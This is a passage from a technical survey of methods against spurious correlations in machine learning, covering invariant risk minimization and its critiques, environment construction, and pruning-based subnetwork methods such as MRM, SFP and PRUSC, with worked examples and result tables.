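The results so far are mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports higher out-of-distribution accuracy for classifiers on sparse autoencoder features than for classifiers on the original image features. Few of these features are active in each image, but a classifier may still use many of them across all images, so the result doesn't directly test a k-sparse rule.

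*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests classifiers that use a single feature out of about 131,000 from a language model. The eight test sets differed from the training data, for example by using another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The one-feature classifiers often generalized worse than ordinary logistic regression. This is consistent with the theorem, because a one-feature rule transfers only if that feature keeps its distribution.

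*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined features for detecting whether a question can be answered from a given text. A few features, each used alone, also worked on some new datasets, in one case as well as a classifier that used all of the model's internal activity. But the standard procedure picks the features that score best on the training domain, so it could miss those that generalize.

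## Predictors required to work in every training environment

Comparing sources of data can separate the bird's shape from the background, which counting features can't do. In the two photographers' collections, the background matched the bird at different rates, while the shape was equally reliable in both. If a classifier that outputs probabilities receives only the background, its best output for a picture with water is a 99% chance of a waterbird in the first collection and 91% in the second, so no single background-only classifier is best in both. If it receives only the shape, its best output for a waterbird's shape is 90% in either collection, so the same classifier can be best in both.

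Invariance methods require a predictor's last step, from features to prediction, to be optimal in every training environment at once. This shrinks the hypothesis space and is also a form of reuse, since one classifier has to serve all the environments. The requirement rules out the background here only because the classifier outputs probabilities. If it output bare labels, "water means waterbird" would be the best rule for predicting from the background in both collections, so a predictor that relied on the background would meet the requirement.

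### Testing subsets of variables

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. If the environments differ but the process that produces the target from its direct causes stays the same, a regression on those causes should work equally well in every environment, while a regression on other variables may not. The method collects all the models whose accuracy is the same in every environment. The causal model is one of them with high probability, and the method also gives confidence intervals for the causal relationships.

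*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure as a search over subsets of variables. For each subset, the procedure fits a regression in each environment and compares the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. It keeps a subset if the residuals have the same distribution in every environment.

This works for a short list of meaningful variables, but the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give about a million. Photographs are harder to handle, because a single pixel is not a cause of anything a designer would want to predict. The test also fails if the target is noisier in one environment than in another, since the residuals then differ even for the right subset. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method was conservative and rejected most of the true causes.

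### One classifier for all environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns the features instead of choosing them from a list. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It then solves

minimize over Φ and w: the sum over training environments e of R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

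where R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. For the usual losses and an unrestricted w, the second line means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in each environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem:

X1 = noise of variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise of variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

The task is to predict Y. X1 is its cause and X2 is its effect. Suppose σ² is 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other. The table gives the best weights for each choice of variables and the resulting mean squared error.

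| Variables used | Best weights, σ² = 1 | Best weights, σ² = 4 | Error, σ² = 1 | Error, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only X1 has the same best weight in both environments. If the representation keeps X2, with or without X1, the best classifier differs between environments, so the constraint excludes that representation. A representation that keeps nothing would also pass, because predicting zero is then best in both environments, but its errors of 2 and 8 are larger than those of X1. IRM therefore selects X1 with a weight of 1. Invariant causal prediction would reject every subset, because the size of the residuals changes in every row.

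The invariant rule, which uses X1 alone, is less accurate on the training data than ordinary training. Its errors in the two environments are 1 and 4. Ordinary training on both environments pooled in equal parts gives weights of about 0.29 on X1 and 0.71 on X2, with errors of 0.59 and 0.84. Outside the training range, the invariant rule can be more accurate. If σ² falls to 0.1, its error is 0.1 and the pooled rule's is 0.52. If σ² is 1 but the variance of the noise in X2 rises from 1 to 10, the invariant rule's error is 1 and the pooled rule's is about 5.2.

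Minimizing the loss in the worst environment, as in group DRO, would not find the predictor that relies on X1 alone. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this method amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses. In this example, minimizing any such average gives X2 a weight between 0.5 and 0.8.

### The penalty used in practice

The constraint contains a separate minimization for each environment, which makes the problem hard to solve for a neural network. A natural penalty, the distance between the best classifiers for the different environments, can be very large even when the representation is nearly right. Suppose a representation keeps X1 and shrinks X2 to a fraction c of its size. When σ² is 1, the best classifier gives the shrunken X2 a weight of 0.5/c, which grows without limit as c approaches zero. The distance therefore grows without limit as the representation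 approaches the right one, and it vanishes only when c is exactly zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues instead let Φ output the prediction itself and fix the classifier as multiplication by w = 1. Their practical method, IRMv1, minimizes

the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

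In the regression example, the penalty picks out the right rule exactly. For a prediction aX1 + bX2, the slope is zero when

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

This can hold for both σ² = 1 and σ² = 4 only if the bracket and b² are both zero. So b must be 0, and a must be 0 or 1. The loss term then rules out a = 0.

On Colored MNIST, where colour points to the wrong label in most test images, Arjovsky and colleagues report these results:

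| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy of a network that never received the colours. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen by a score that included test accuracy, while ERM's were chosen arbitrarily. They repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods and squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected the IRMv1 network using only the training environments, its test loss was notably worse than if it had always predicted zero, midway between the two labels. The penalty can therefore remove a shortcut,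 but someone without access to the test environment might not have found the settings that do it.

### Making environments out of one dataset

IRM needs training data separated by source, but the standard practice of shuffling data removes that separation. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test data would have similar mixes of writers.

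Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, divide a dataset into environments again. All environments share a feature extractor, but each has its own linear classifier with weights W_e. Training minimizes

the sum of the losses in all environments + λ · (variance of W_e across environments)

At test time, the model uses the average of the classifiers. The penalty favours features that the same weights can use in every environment. It resembles the distance that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected. Here, though, the classifiers learn gradually under the penalty instead of being set to the optimum for each environment, which probably makes the penalty better behaved. Dividing the variance by the size of the weights also raised accuracy slightly.

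The main test was VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures in which the usual answer to each type of question changes between training and test. For "What sport…" questions, the most common answer is tennis in training and skiing at test. The dataset labels each question with one of 65 types, and Teney and colleagues distributed these types at random over 15 environments. The link from "What sport" to tennis then exists mainly in one environment, so a classifier that used it would need weights that training in the other environments does not favor. The table shows accuracy on questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

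| Training | Held-out training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Random environments | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Environments from clustering the questions' words | 54.1% | 46.4% |
| Environments from question types | 53.9% | 47.6% |
| Environments without the variance penalty | 40.8% | 39.1% |

The most informative result is in the second row, where random environments brought almost no gain. The improvement must therefore come from the knowledge used to make the split. Here the designers knew that a model should not rely too much on the general form of a question. Clustering doesn't need labels for the question types, but it relies on the same knowledge.

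Gains elsewhere were smaller. On GQA, another set of questions about pictures, the environments contained different wordings of the same questions. Using these environments helped when training data was scarce but made no visible difference on the full dataset. Treating two datasets of picture questions as separate environments, rather than pooling them, raised accuracy from 63.3% to 63.8%, a gain close to the variation between training runs.

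### Too few environments

With several spurious features, a learner may find a combination of them that looks stable. Suppose two features, the background and the lighting, each take values that average m for waterbirds and −m for landbirds, with independent noise of variance 1. In one photographer's pictures, m is 3 for the background and 1 for the lighting. In the other's, m is 1 for the background and 3 for the lighting. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does, because it averages 4 for waterbirds and −4 for landbirds in both collections. The same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both, so it passes the test although it uses nothing about the bird. It would fail if the test included a third photographer's pictures in which m was 1 for both features.

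*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the general result for a model of this kind, where the observed data is a linear mixture of core and spurious features. If there are more training environments than spurious features, every nontrivial linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint uses none of the spurious features. Otherwise, there is a solution that uses some of them and has a lower training loss than the best invariant rule, so IRM selects it over that rule. Some solutions that satisfy the constraint use only spurious features and still have lower error than the invariant rule in environments where those features are strong enough.

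The theorem assumes unlimited data in each environment, so more photographs from the same sources would not help. If images have hundreds of independent spurious properties, the designer needs hundreds of sources.

However, the threshold depends on how the environments vary. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations with ten core features, ten spurious features and only three environments, and IRM recovered the true weights far more accurately than ERM in most cases. The regression example suggests why. If X2 were ten numbers instead of one, each with its own noise of variance 1, the term b² would become the sum of the ten squared weights, and two values of σ² would still force all ten weights to zero. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, each environment can shift each spurious feature separately, which allows more accidental matches.

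Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear predictors is more negative. They construct a predictor that uses only the core features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features everywhere else. On the training data it is almost identical to the ideal predictor, and its penalty is close to zero when there are many spurious features. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like the ERM solution, and it gets almost everything wrong if the correlation there is reversed strongly enough. The only general protection is training environments that cover the range of possible test environments, and they expect ERM or group DRO to do just as well in that case.

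The construction proves that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. A network may not tend to learn a rule that changes abruptly just beyond its training data.

### What the penalty fails to detect

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem that adding more environments of a similar kind does not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, a digit class and a colour, each equal to 1 or −1. The digit class differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour differs from it in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% of cases in the test environment. The table lists each predictor's loss, which is half the squared error.

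| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM requiring only a slope of zero | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact version ignores colour and has the same loss in every environment. The version in the last row, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, relies on colour more than ERM does.

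This happens because the slope measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help. When digit and colour agree on the label 1, this predictor outputs 0.96, while the true average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When the digit indicates 1 and the colour −1, it outputs 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Its outputs are slightly too far from zero when digit and colour agree, which is common, and too close to zero when they disagree, which is rare, and the two errors cancel in the slope. Adding any number of training environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the result.

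All three predictors choose the label that the digit indicates, so their accuracy is 90% in every environment and only their confidence suffers. The effect was weaker in neural networks trained on the corresponding images, where IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but had about the same test loss.

Limited data adds another difficulty, because even a stable feature relates to the label slightly differently in each sample. To imitate this sampling noise, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in a solvable example by at most half a percentage point. The strict version of the penalty then had only a useless solution, which always predicted zero. A moderate λ tolerates some noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

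According to another of their theorems, two environments may be enough for the exact constraint. The theorem assumes that the inputs take finitely many values and that the probabilities vary smoothly, in a precise sense, from one environment to another. The inputs can then be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a spurious grouping is unlikely to match in both environments by coincidence. But with continuous features, as in the example of background and lighting, a learner can adjust the mixture of features until it matches.

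### The comparison with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether methods of this kind help in realistic settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, built DomainBed, a test suite with seven multi-domain datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three ways of selecting a model. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched or beat the state of the art across all the datasets. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The lack of such a rule is the weakness that Kamath and colleagues found in the Colored MNIST experiment.

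This doesn't contradict the result on coloured digits, where the correlation reverses at test time. Under the milder shifts common between natural sources, a method that discards every unstable feature may lose more than it gains, as happened in Machlanski and colleagues' artificial data. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested another reason for ERM's success. When people label pictures by looking at them, the link from picture to label is much the same everywhere, so a network that learns it well gains little from an extra constraint.

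Invariance can also fail to help even when the core feature determines the label. The earlier classifier that gave the bird's shape a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 0.6 classified every training image correctly, so multiplying its scores by a large number brings the loss close to zero in any environment made from those images. Comparing environments then reveals no fault, yet the classifier fails on a blurred bird with the wrong background.

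Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study this problem for linear classifiers. They prove that classification needs much stronger limits on how the data may shift than regression does, and that without them out-of-distribution generalization is impossible. Even with those limits, invariance alone is not enough. They therefore add an information bottleneck, which constrains how much information the representation keeps about the input. If the shape already determines the label, the background adds no useful information, so the constraint favours dropping it. They prove that this helps with key failures in such cases and preserves IRM's successes where the core features carry only part of the information about the label.

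The bottleneck narrows the hypothesis space much as a limit on the number of features does, and it has a similar weakness. A top-left pixel that is red in every training image carries no information in those images, so the bottleneck does not penalize keeping it. Other work narrows the space by combining IRM with masks that remove some of a network's weights.

### Invariance methods in 2025 and 2026

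The objections to IRM have become standard teaching. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways invariance objectives can fail. There may be too few environments, or the environment labels may not reflect what actually varies. The representation may keep only features that are stable but useless, or training may optimize the objective poorly.

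IRM is still used as a baseline, for example in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which regularizes image classifiers through visual explanations of their predictions. Other methods build on it, including the one in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) for changing what a model of text and images has learned.

Much of the newer work concerns where the environments come from. Many methods for graph data build on IRM, but *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) argues that they need well-defined environments, and that environments inferred by clustering may not match the real ones. It therefore looks for a method that doesn't depend on IRM. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, keep the idea of invariance but construct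 the environments themselves, as sets of problems with the same logical structure, because ordinary reasoning datasets aren't sorted that way.

Lopez-Paz (2026) concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited", and gives two reasons. A label provides only a few bits of information about which mechanism produced it, and the exact problem is so hard to solve that researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1.

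He still thinks invariance is the right criterion and proposes applying it when language models answer questions. The model first lists perspectives that might change its answer, such as those of three medical specialists considering the same symptoms. It then answers from each perspective and extracts what the answers have in common, abstaining if they share nothing. Written reasoning might reveal a shortcut that a label alone would not, for instance if the model identifies a waterbird only by the water behind it. This requires the reasoning to accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

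The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that different prompts to one model are not independent sources, because an error found throughout its training corpus can appear in every answer. He recommends using other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments to address such errors.

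## Subnetworks selected to drop spurious features

A trained network that relies on the background may still contain weights that respond to the bird. If so, setting the right weights to zero would leave a subnetwork that classifies by shape. The methods in this section look for such a subnetwork and differ mainly in how they decide which weights to cut.

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

A binary mask gives each weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove). A network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible masks, far too many to try, and gradient descent can't move a 0 towards a 1 in small steps. The Gumbel-sigmoid relaxation gets around this by giving each weight a logit π, an ordinary number that gradient descent can adjust. The search keeps the weight with probability sigmoid(π) = 1/(1 + e^(−π)), and the weights themselves stay frozen. Each step of the search works as follows:

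1. For each weight, draw random noise n from a logistic distribution (the difference of two Gumbel variables, hence the name) and compute s = sigmoid((π + n)/τ), where the constant τ is called the temperature.
2. Set the mask m to 1 if s is above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply each weight by its mask, run the network and compute the loss.
4. Adjust π as if the network had used s instead of m.

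The last step is an approximation. A jump from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would never change π, but s varies smoothly. Suppose a weight's logit is 0.5, its sampled noise is −1 and τ = 1. Then s is 0.38, and the weight is left out of this step. But s still has a slope of 0.24 with respect to π, so if restoring the weight would lower the loss according to the gradient, its logit rises and it is more likely to be included next time.

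The search usually minimizes

average loss + α · (sum of all π)

The second term pushes every logit down with the same strength α, so a weight stays in the subnetwork only if it lowers the loss enough to offset that push. The final subnetwork consists of the weights whose logits are above zero.

### Modular risk minimization

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, use this search in a method called modular risk minimization (MRM). It has three stages:

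1. Train the full network by ERM.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask on the same training data, using the objective above.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values before training, fix all the others at zero, and train the subnetwork from scratch.

The reset comes from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger "functional" version, which is that some subnetwork trained this way does better than the full network out of distribution.

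Their motivation is a result about linear classifiers. Each input has one core feature, which always equals the label (1 or −1), and D spurious features. In training, each spurious feature independently equals the label with a probability above 1/2 + c/2, for some constant c between 0 and 1. At test time, each does so with probability 1/2. The result compares two classifiers whose weights have a norm of 1. One spreads its weight evenly over the spurious features and gives the core feature none. The other has the largest margin possible with at most two non-zero weights.

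Suppose there are 100 spurious features, each right 90% of the time in training. On average, 90 of them point to the correct label and 10 to the wrong one. Each has a weight of 0.1, so the average score is 8, while the core feature alone gives a score of 1. A learner biased towards large margins will therefore favour the spurious classifier, which makes almost no training errors. At test time, that classifier is right half the time, while the sparse classifier is always right. No two spurious features fit all the training examples, so the sparse classifier has to rely on the core feature.

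The paper bounds the spurious classifier's training error by 2e^(−2c²D). That exponent appears too large, because with ten features that are each right 90% of the time, the true error exceeds the bound. The standard Hoeffding inequality gives e^(−c²D/2), which leads to the same conclusion for large D.

Sparsity helps here because the spurious information is spread over many features and the core information is in one, the opposite of the earlier example with the blue pixel. In networks, moreover, the mask limits the number of weights, not the number of features. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that their digit networks resemble the case where sparsity helps. In the first layer of a network trained on coloured digits, the weights useful for recognizing colour were more widespread than those useful for recognizing the digit.

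### Whether a biased network contains a good subnetwork

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the ten digits its own colour. In one training environment, every image has its digit's colour. In the other environment, 90% of the images do, and the rest have random colours. The test colours are all random, so a network that used only colour would score 10%. Unlike in Colored MNIST, every label is correct, so the digit's shape predicts the label perfectly.

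They then split the randomly coloured images in half. They used one half to search for a mask that made the ERM-trained network recognize digits, and the other half to test the masked network. It was much more accurate than the full network, even though its remaining weights were unchanged from ERM training.

This shows that a suitable mask exists, but it may be weaker evidence of what the network had learned. Choosing which of many thousands of weights to keep is a form of training, and here the training images had no link between colour and digit. The search may have built a digit-reading subnetwork from useful parts instead of finding one that already existed. Running the same search on an untrained network would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

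To test the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, they took a mask found with randomly coloured images, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrained them on the biased training data alone. This "oracle" subnetwork beat the full network by a wide margin on random colours and matched it on the training distribution. Random subnetworks of the same size stayed below 60%, about the level of ERM, so having fewer weights was not enough to produce the improvement.

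The oracle's advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues kept the mask but drew new starting weights. The advantage therefore depends on combining the mask with particular starting weights, and the search had used images from the test distribution to choose that combination. The experiment establishes that a good subnetwork exists for these digits, but not that anyone could find it without such images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using them makes the comparison with ERM unfair.

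Initial values don't always matter so much. Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019), in *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, pruned networks that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Within a product category, subnetworks with new random weights did about as well as those with the original weights until pruning had removed about 96% of the weights. Masks found on one category, such as books, also worked to some extent on others, such as electronics. But Desai and colleagues retrained each subnetwork on the new category, so their result doesn't show that a mask can protect against a shortcut when the new data is unavailable.

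Later work also supports the claim that such subnetworks exist. In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) report that ordinarily trained networks typically contain an unbiased subnetwork that works without fine-tuning.

### Whether MRM can find it without test data

MRM itself searches for the mask using only training data. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the coloured digits and on two sets of objects cut from photographs, one pasted onto plain colours and the other onto real scenes. Each of the ten object classes has its own background. In the two training environments, that background appears in 80% and 60% of the class's images for colours, and in 90% and 70% for scenes. Test backgrounds are random.

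They also tested MRM with IRM, group DRO or risk extrapolation (REx) in place of the average loss in all three stages. REx penalizes differences in loss between environments. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training objective | Digits, full network | Digits, with MRM | Objects on colours, full network | Objects on colours, with MRM | Objects on scenes, full network | Objects on scenes, with MRM |
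|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8% | 73.0% | 43.7% | 54.9% | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| IRM | 59.3% | 70.9% | 45.4% | 52.4% | 37.2% | 39.1% |
| REx | 75.6% | 82.1% | 47.2% | 55.5% | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| Group DRO | 78.3% | 85.5% | 52.0% | 55.2% | 36.3% | 39.1% |

MRM improved every figure. It recovered a little over a third of the accuracy that ERM had lost compared with a network trained on randomly coloured digits, which reached 99.0%. The gains on real scenes were only 2 to 3 points, although training on random scenes reached 56.5%. Differences of that size are close to the variation between runs, but all four were improvements.

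MRM's objective does not rule out using colour. A subnetwork that used only colour would classify about 95% of the training digits correctly, if the two environments are the same size. The search selects shape because shape also predicts the labels of the remaining digits and, apparently, because using it takes fewer weights. The same search should select colour when labels are as noisy as those of Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor in training. Zhang and colleagues say they left out label noise so that the search could find the core feature.

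In *SFP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on their own versions of the three datasets while testing a pruning method of the same name. The table shows the accuracy of each objective alone, with MRM, and with SFP.

| Dataset | Objective | Full network | With MRM | With SFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ERM | 62.2% | 81.0% | 84.3% |
| Digits | IRM | 78.0% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
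| Digits | REx | 87.8% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Digits | Group DRO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 85.2% |
| Objects on colours | ERM | 59.2% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Objects on colours | IRM | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Objects on colours | REx | 64.7% | 64.5% | 66.1% |
| Objects on colours | Group DRO | 66.8% | 66.2% | 68.4% |
| Objects on scenes | ERM | 27.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Objects on scenes | IRM | 36.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
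| Objects on scenes | REx | 36.7% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
| Objects on scenes | Group DRO | 31.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |

MRM again improved accuracy on digits, by 4 to 19 points, but on objects it changed accuracy by only −1.9 to +1.6 points. The developers of a competing method ran this test, and their setup must have differed from the original. ERM scored 15 points higher than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on plain-colour backgrounds and 10 points lower on scenes, even though the backgrounds matched the objects equally often in both experiments. MRM's benefit on photographs therefore seems to depend on training details that neither paper isolates.

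*SFP* also criticizes MRM for relying on test-domain data. The oracle experiments do, but the method itself uses only training data.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports that its mask search extracts "bias-free" subnetworks from ordinary networks without an unbiased training set and without changing the remaining weights. This result isn't fully independent of the earlier claim that such subnetworks exist, since De Moura Matos, who worked on *Debiasing surgeon*, hosts the paper's code.

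### Cutting what the easy images use

MRM treats all training images alike, while SFP treats those with a low loss as suspect. If most training digits have their usual colour, a network learns those images first, and the exceptions keep a high loss. SFP therefore assumes that an image with a loss below a certain threshold contains the spurious feature, and minimizes

average loss + η · (average size of the network's features on the low-loss images)

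where η sets the strength of the penalty. A green 2 activates the features for colour and for shape, and the penalty weakens both. But the network also needs the shape features for a 2 in an unusual colour, and that image has a high loss and no penalty. Training can therefore restore the shape features more easily than the colour features. SFP then removes the directions in feature space that have become weakest.

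Wang and colleagues found that SFP beat both the full network and MRM in all twelve comparisons. On digits, REx alone reached 87.8%, and adding SFP brought it to within a point of the 94.0% from training on random colours. On scenes, SFP added only 0.5 to 1.2 points, and the best result was more than 7 points below the 45.5% from training on random scenes. Wang and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs, so gains this small are weak evidence.

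An image may also have a low loss because its object is unusually clear, in which case the penalty weakens the right feature. Once the network has memorized the exceptions, their loss is low too, and the threshold no longer separates them from the other images. The paper's formula for the threshold depends on the share of exceptions in the training data, which a designer would have to know or estimate.

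### Cutting what holds clusters together

A network's internal features can reveal a shortcut even when every training image has a low loss. The last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, and images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the lists from a network trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA images. With eight clusters, 97.3% of images matched their cluster's majority gender and 97.0% matched its majority hair colour, although the network was trained using only hair colour labels.

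Their method, PRUSC (short for "pruning spurious correlations"), uses the clusters in place of group labels:

1. Cluster the training images and select a subset, typically a tenth of the data, with equally many images from each class. This includes every image in a cluster where at least 90% of the images belong to another class, since such images probably contradict the shortcut. The rest come evenly from the other clusters.
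2. Learn a mask on this subset, with a contrastive loss added to the usual loss and sparsity penalty.
3. Fine-tune the surviving weights on the same subset for a few passes.

The contrastive loss compares an image with "positives", which have the same label but come from other clusters, and "negatives", which come from its own cluster whatever their label. If z is the image's list of numbers and z_i is that of another image, the loss is

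− sum over positives i of log [ e^(z·z_i/τ) / (sum over positives and negatives j of e^(z·z_j/τ)) ]

The contrastive loss is low when an image's representation lies closer to its positives than to its negatives. To lower the loss, the representation of a blond woman in a cluster of women must therefore move away from the others in the cluster and towards blond people elsewhere. Weights that arrange images by gender make this harder, so the search tends to remove them.

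Le and colleagues tested PRUSC on CelebA, Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Nearly half of the benign lesions in ISIC appear next to a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. For the test, the researchers digitally added patches to malignant images. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, and DCWP, an earlier mask search that starts from images the ordinary network misclassified.

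| Method | Uses group labels | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.7% | 59.0% | 87.0% |
| DFR | yes | 88.3% | 77.7% | 91.5% |
| DCWP | no | 73.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% |
| PRUSC | no | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |

The ISIC result is the most striking because PRUSC's training data contained no malignant lesions with patches, while group DRO and DFR received artificial examples of them. Benign lesions without patches may explain the result, since the contrastive loss can weaken the patch feature by pulling benign images with and without patches together. On Waterbirds, PRUSC gained less and trailed the methods that use group labels, which also benefit from that dataset's balanced validation set.

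Because PRUSC doesn't target a named attribute, it may weaken several shortcuts at once. In a smaller network trained on CelebA, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 91.0% on blond men and from 42.3% to 92.1% on blond people with beards, although the test set has only 64 images of the second group. But when Le and colleagues divided the images by age instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%. The drop was among older people who were not blond, perhaps because grey hair is easy to mistake for blond.

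PRUSC worked best on CelebA when it removed 40% to 50% of the weights. Average accuracy stayed almost flat until about 70% were removed, so it would have been a poor way to choose the amount. Le and colleagues removed about half the weights on all three datasets, but someone with a new dataset and no group labels could do little to check whether half was right.

Another experiment on CelebA separates the effect of the mask from that of the balanced subset.

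| Procedure | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, ordinary training | 89.4% | 48.5% |
| Full network, fine-tuned on the balanced subset | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Mask learned without the contrastive loss, then fine-tuned | 91.5% | 41.8% |
| Mask learned with the contrastive loss, not fine-tuned | 89.6% | 43.7% |
| Mask learned with the contrastive loss, then fine-tuned (PRUSC) | 90.1% | 89.6% |

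PRUSC gained 41 points here, 30 of which came from fine-tuning on images chosen by clustering, without any mask. The subnetwork added about 11. Without fine-tuning, the subnetwork was no better than the original network. This seems to conflict with the claim of Nahon and colleagues that a usable subnetwork needs no fine-tuning, though the two methods search for it differently.

### What ordinary pruning does to minority groups

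Engineers usually prune networks to save memory and computing time, without considering shortcuts. The objective then favors weights that lower the average loss, so it does little to preserve weights that help with a small group. In the CelebA data that Le and colleagues used, blond men are 1.5% of the training images. A weight that lowered the loss on each of those images by 1 would lower the average by only 0.015, the same as a weight that lowered the loss on every image by 0.015. A strong enough sparsity penalty would remove both weights.

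The third row of the table above shows results for this kind of pruning. The mask search used only the ordinary loss and the sparsity penalty. Average accuracy rose by 2 points and worst-group accuracy fell by 7, although Le and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as unchanged. After fine-tuning on the balanced subset, the full network reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% and the pruned one only 41.8%, so pruning seems to have removed weights that the fine-tuning needed.

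This evidence comes from one dataset, with no measure of variation between runs. If the mask search used the balanced subset, as it does in PRUSC, the rarity of blond men can't be the whole explanation either. The result is also relevant to MRM, whose search has the same objective. Unlike this procedure, MRM resets and retrains the surviving weights after the search, but on this natural dataset the objective did not lead to a subnetwork that ignored gender.

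### Penalizing features that few later features use

Instead of searching for a mask after training, Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, learn it while the network trains on data from several environments. They hypothesize that the necessary features are those that many specialized features in the next layer reuse across environments. To favour such features, they add two penalties to the training loss:

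specialization penalty = sum over features of (sum of π over the feature's outgoing weights)²

reuse penalty = sum over features of √(sum of π² over the feature's outgoing weights)

Here a feature is the output of one neuron, and π is the probability of keeping a weight. The specialization penalty increases when one feature feeds many others, which encourages features in the next layer to draw on different inputs. The reuse penalty has the form of a group lasso, which can push all of a feature's outgoing weights to zero at once. It removes some features completely and adds little penalty for extra connections from the remaining ones.

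The two penalties pull in opposite directions, as one can see by arranging 16 connections in three ways, each kept with probability 1.

| Arrangement | Specialization penalty | Reuse penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features, each feeding 1 later feature | 16 | 16 |
| 4 features, each feeding 4 | 64 | 8 |
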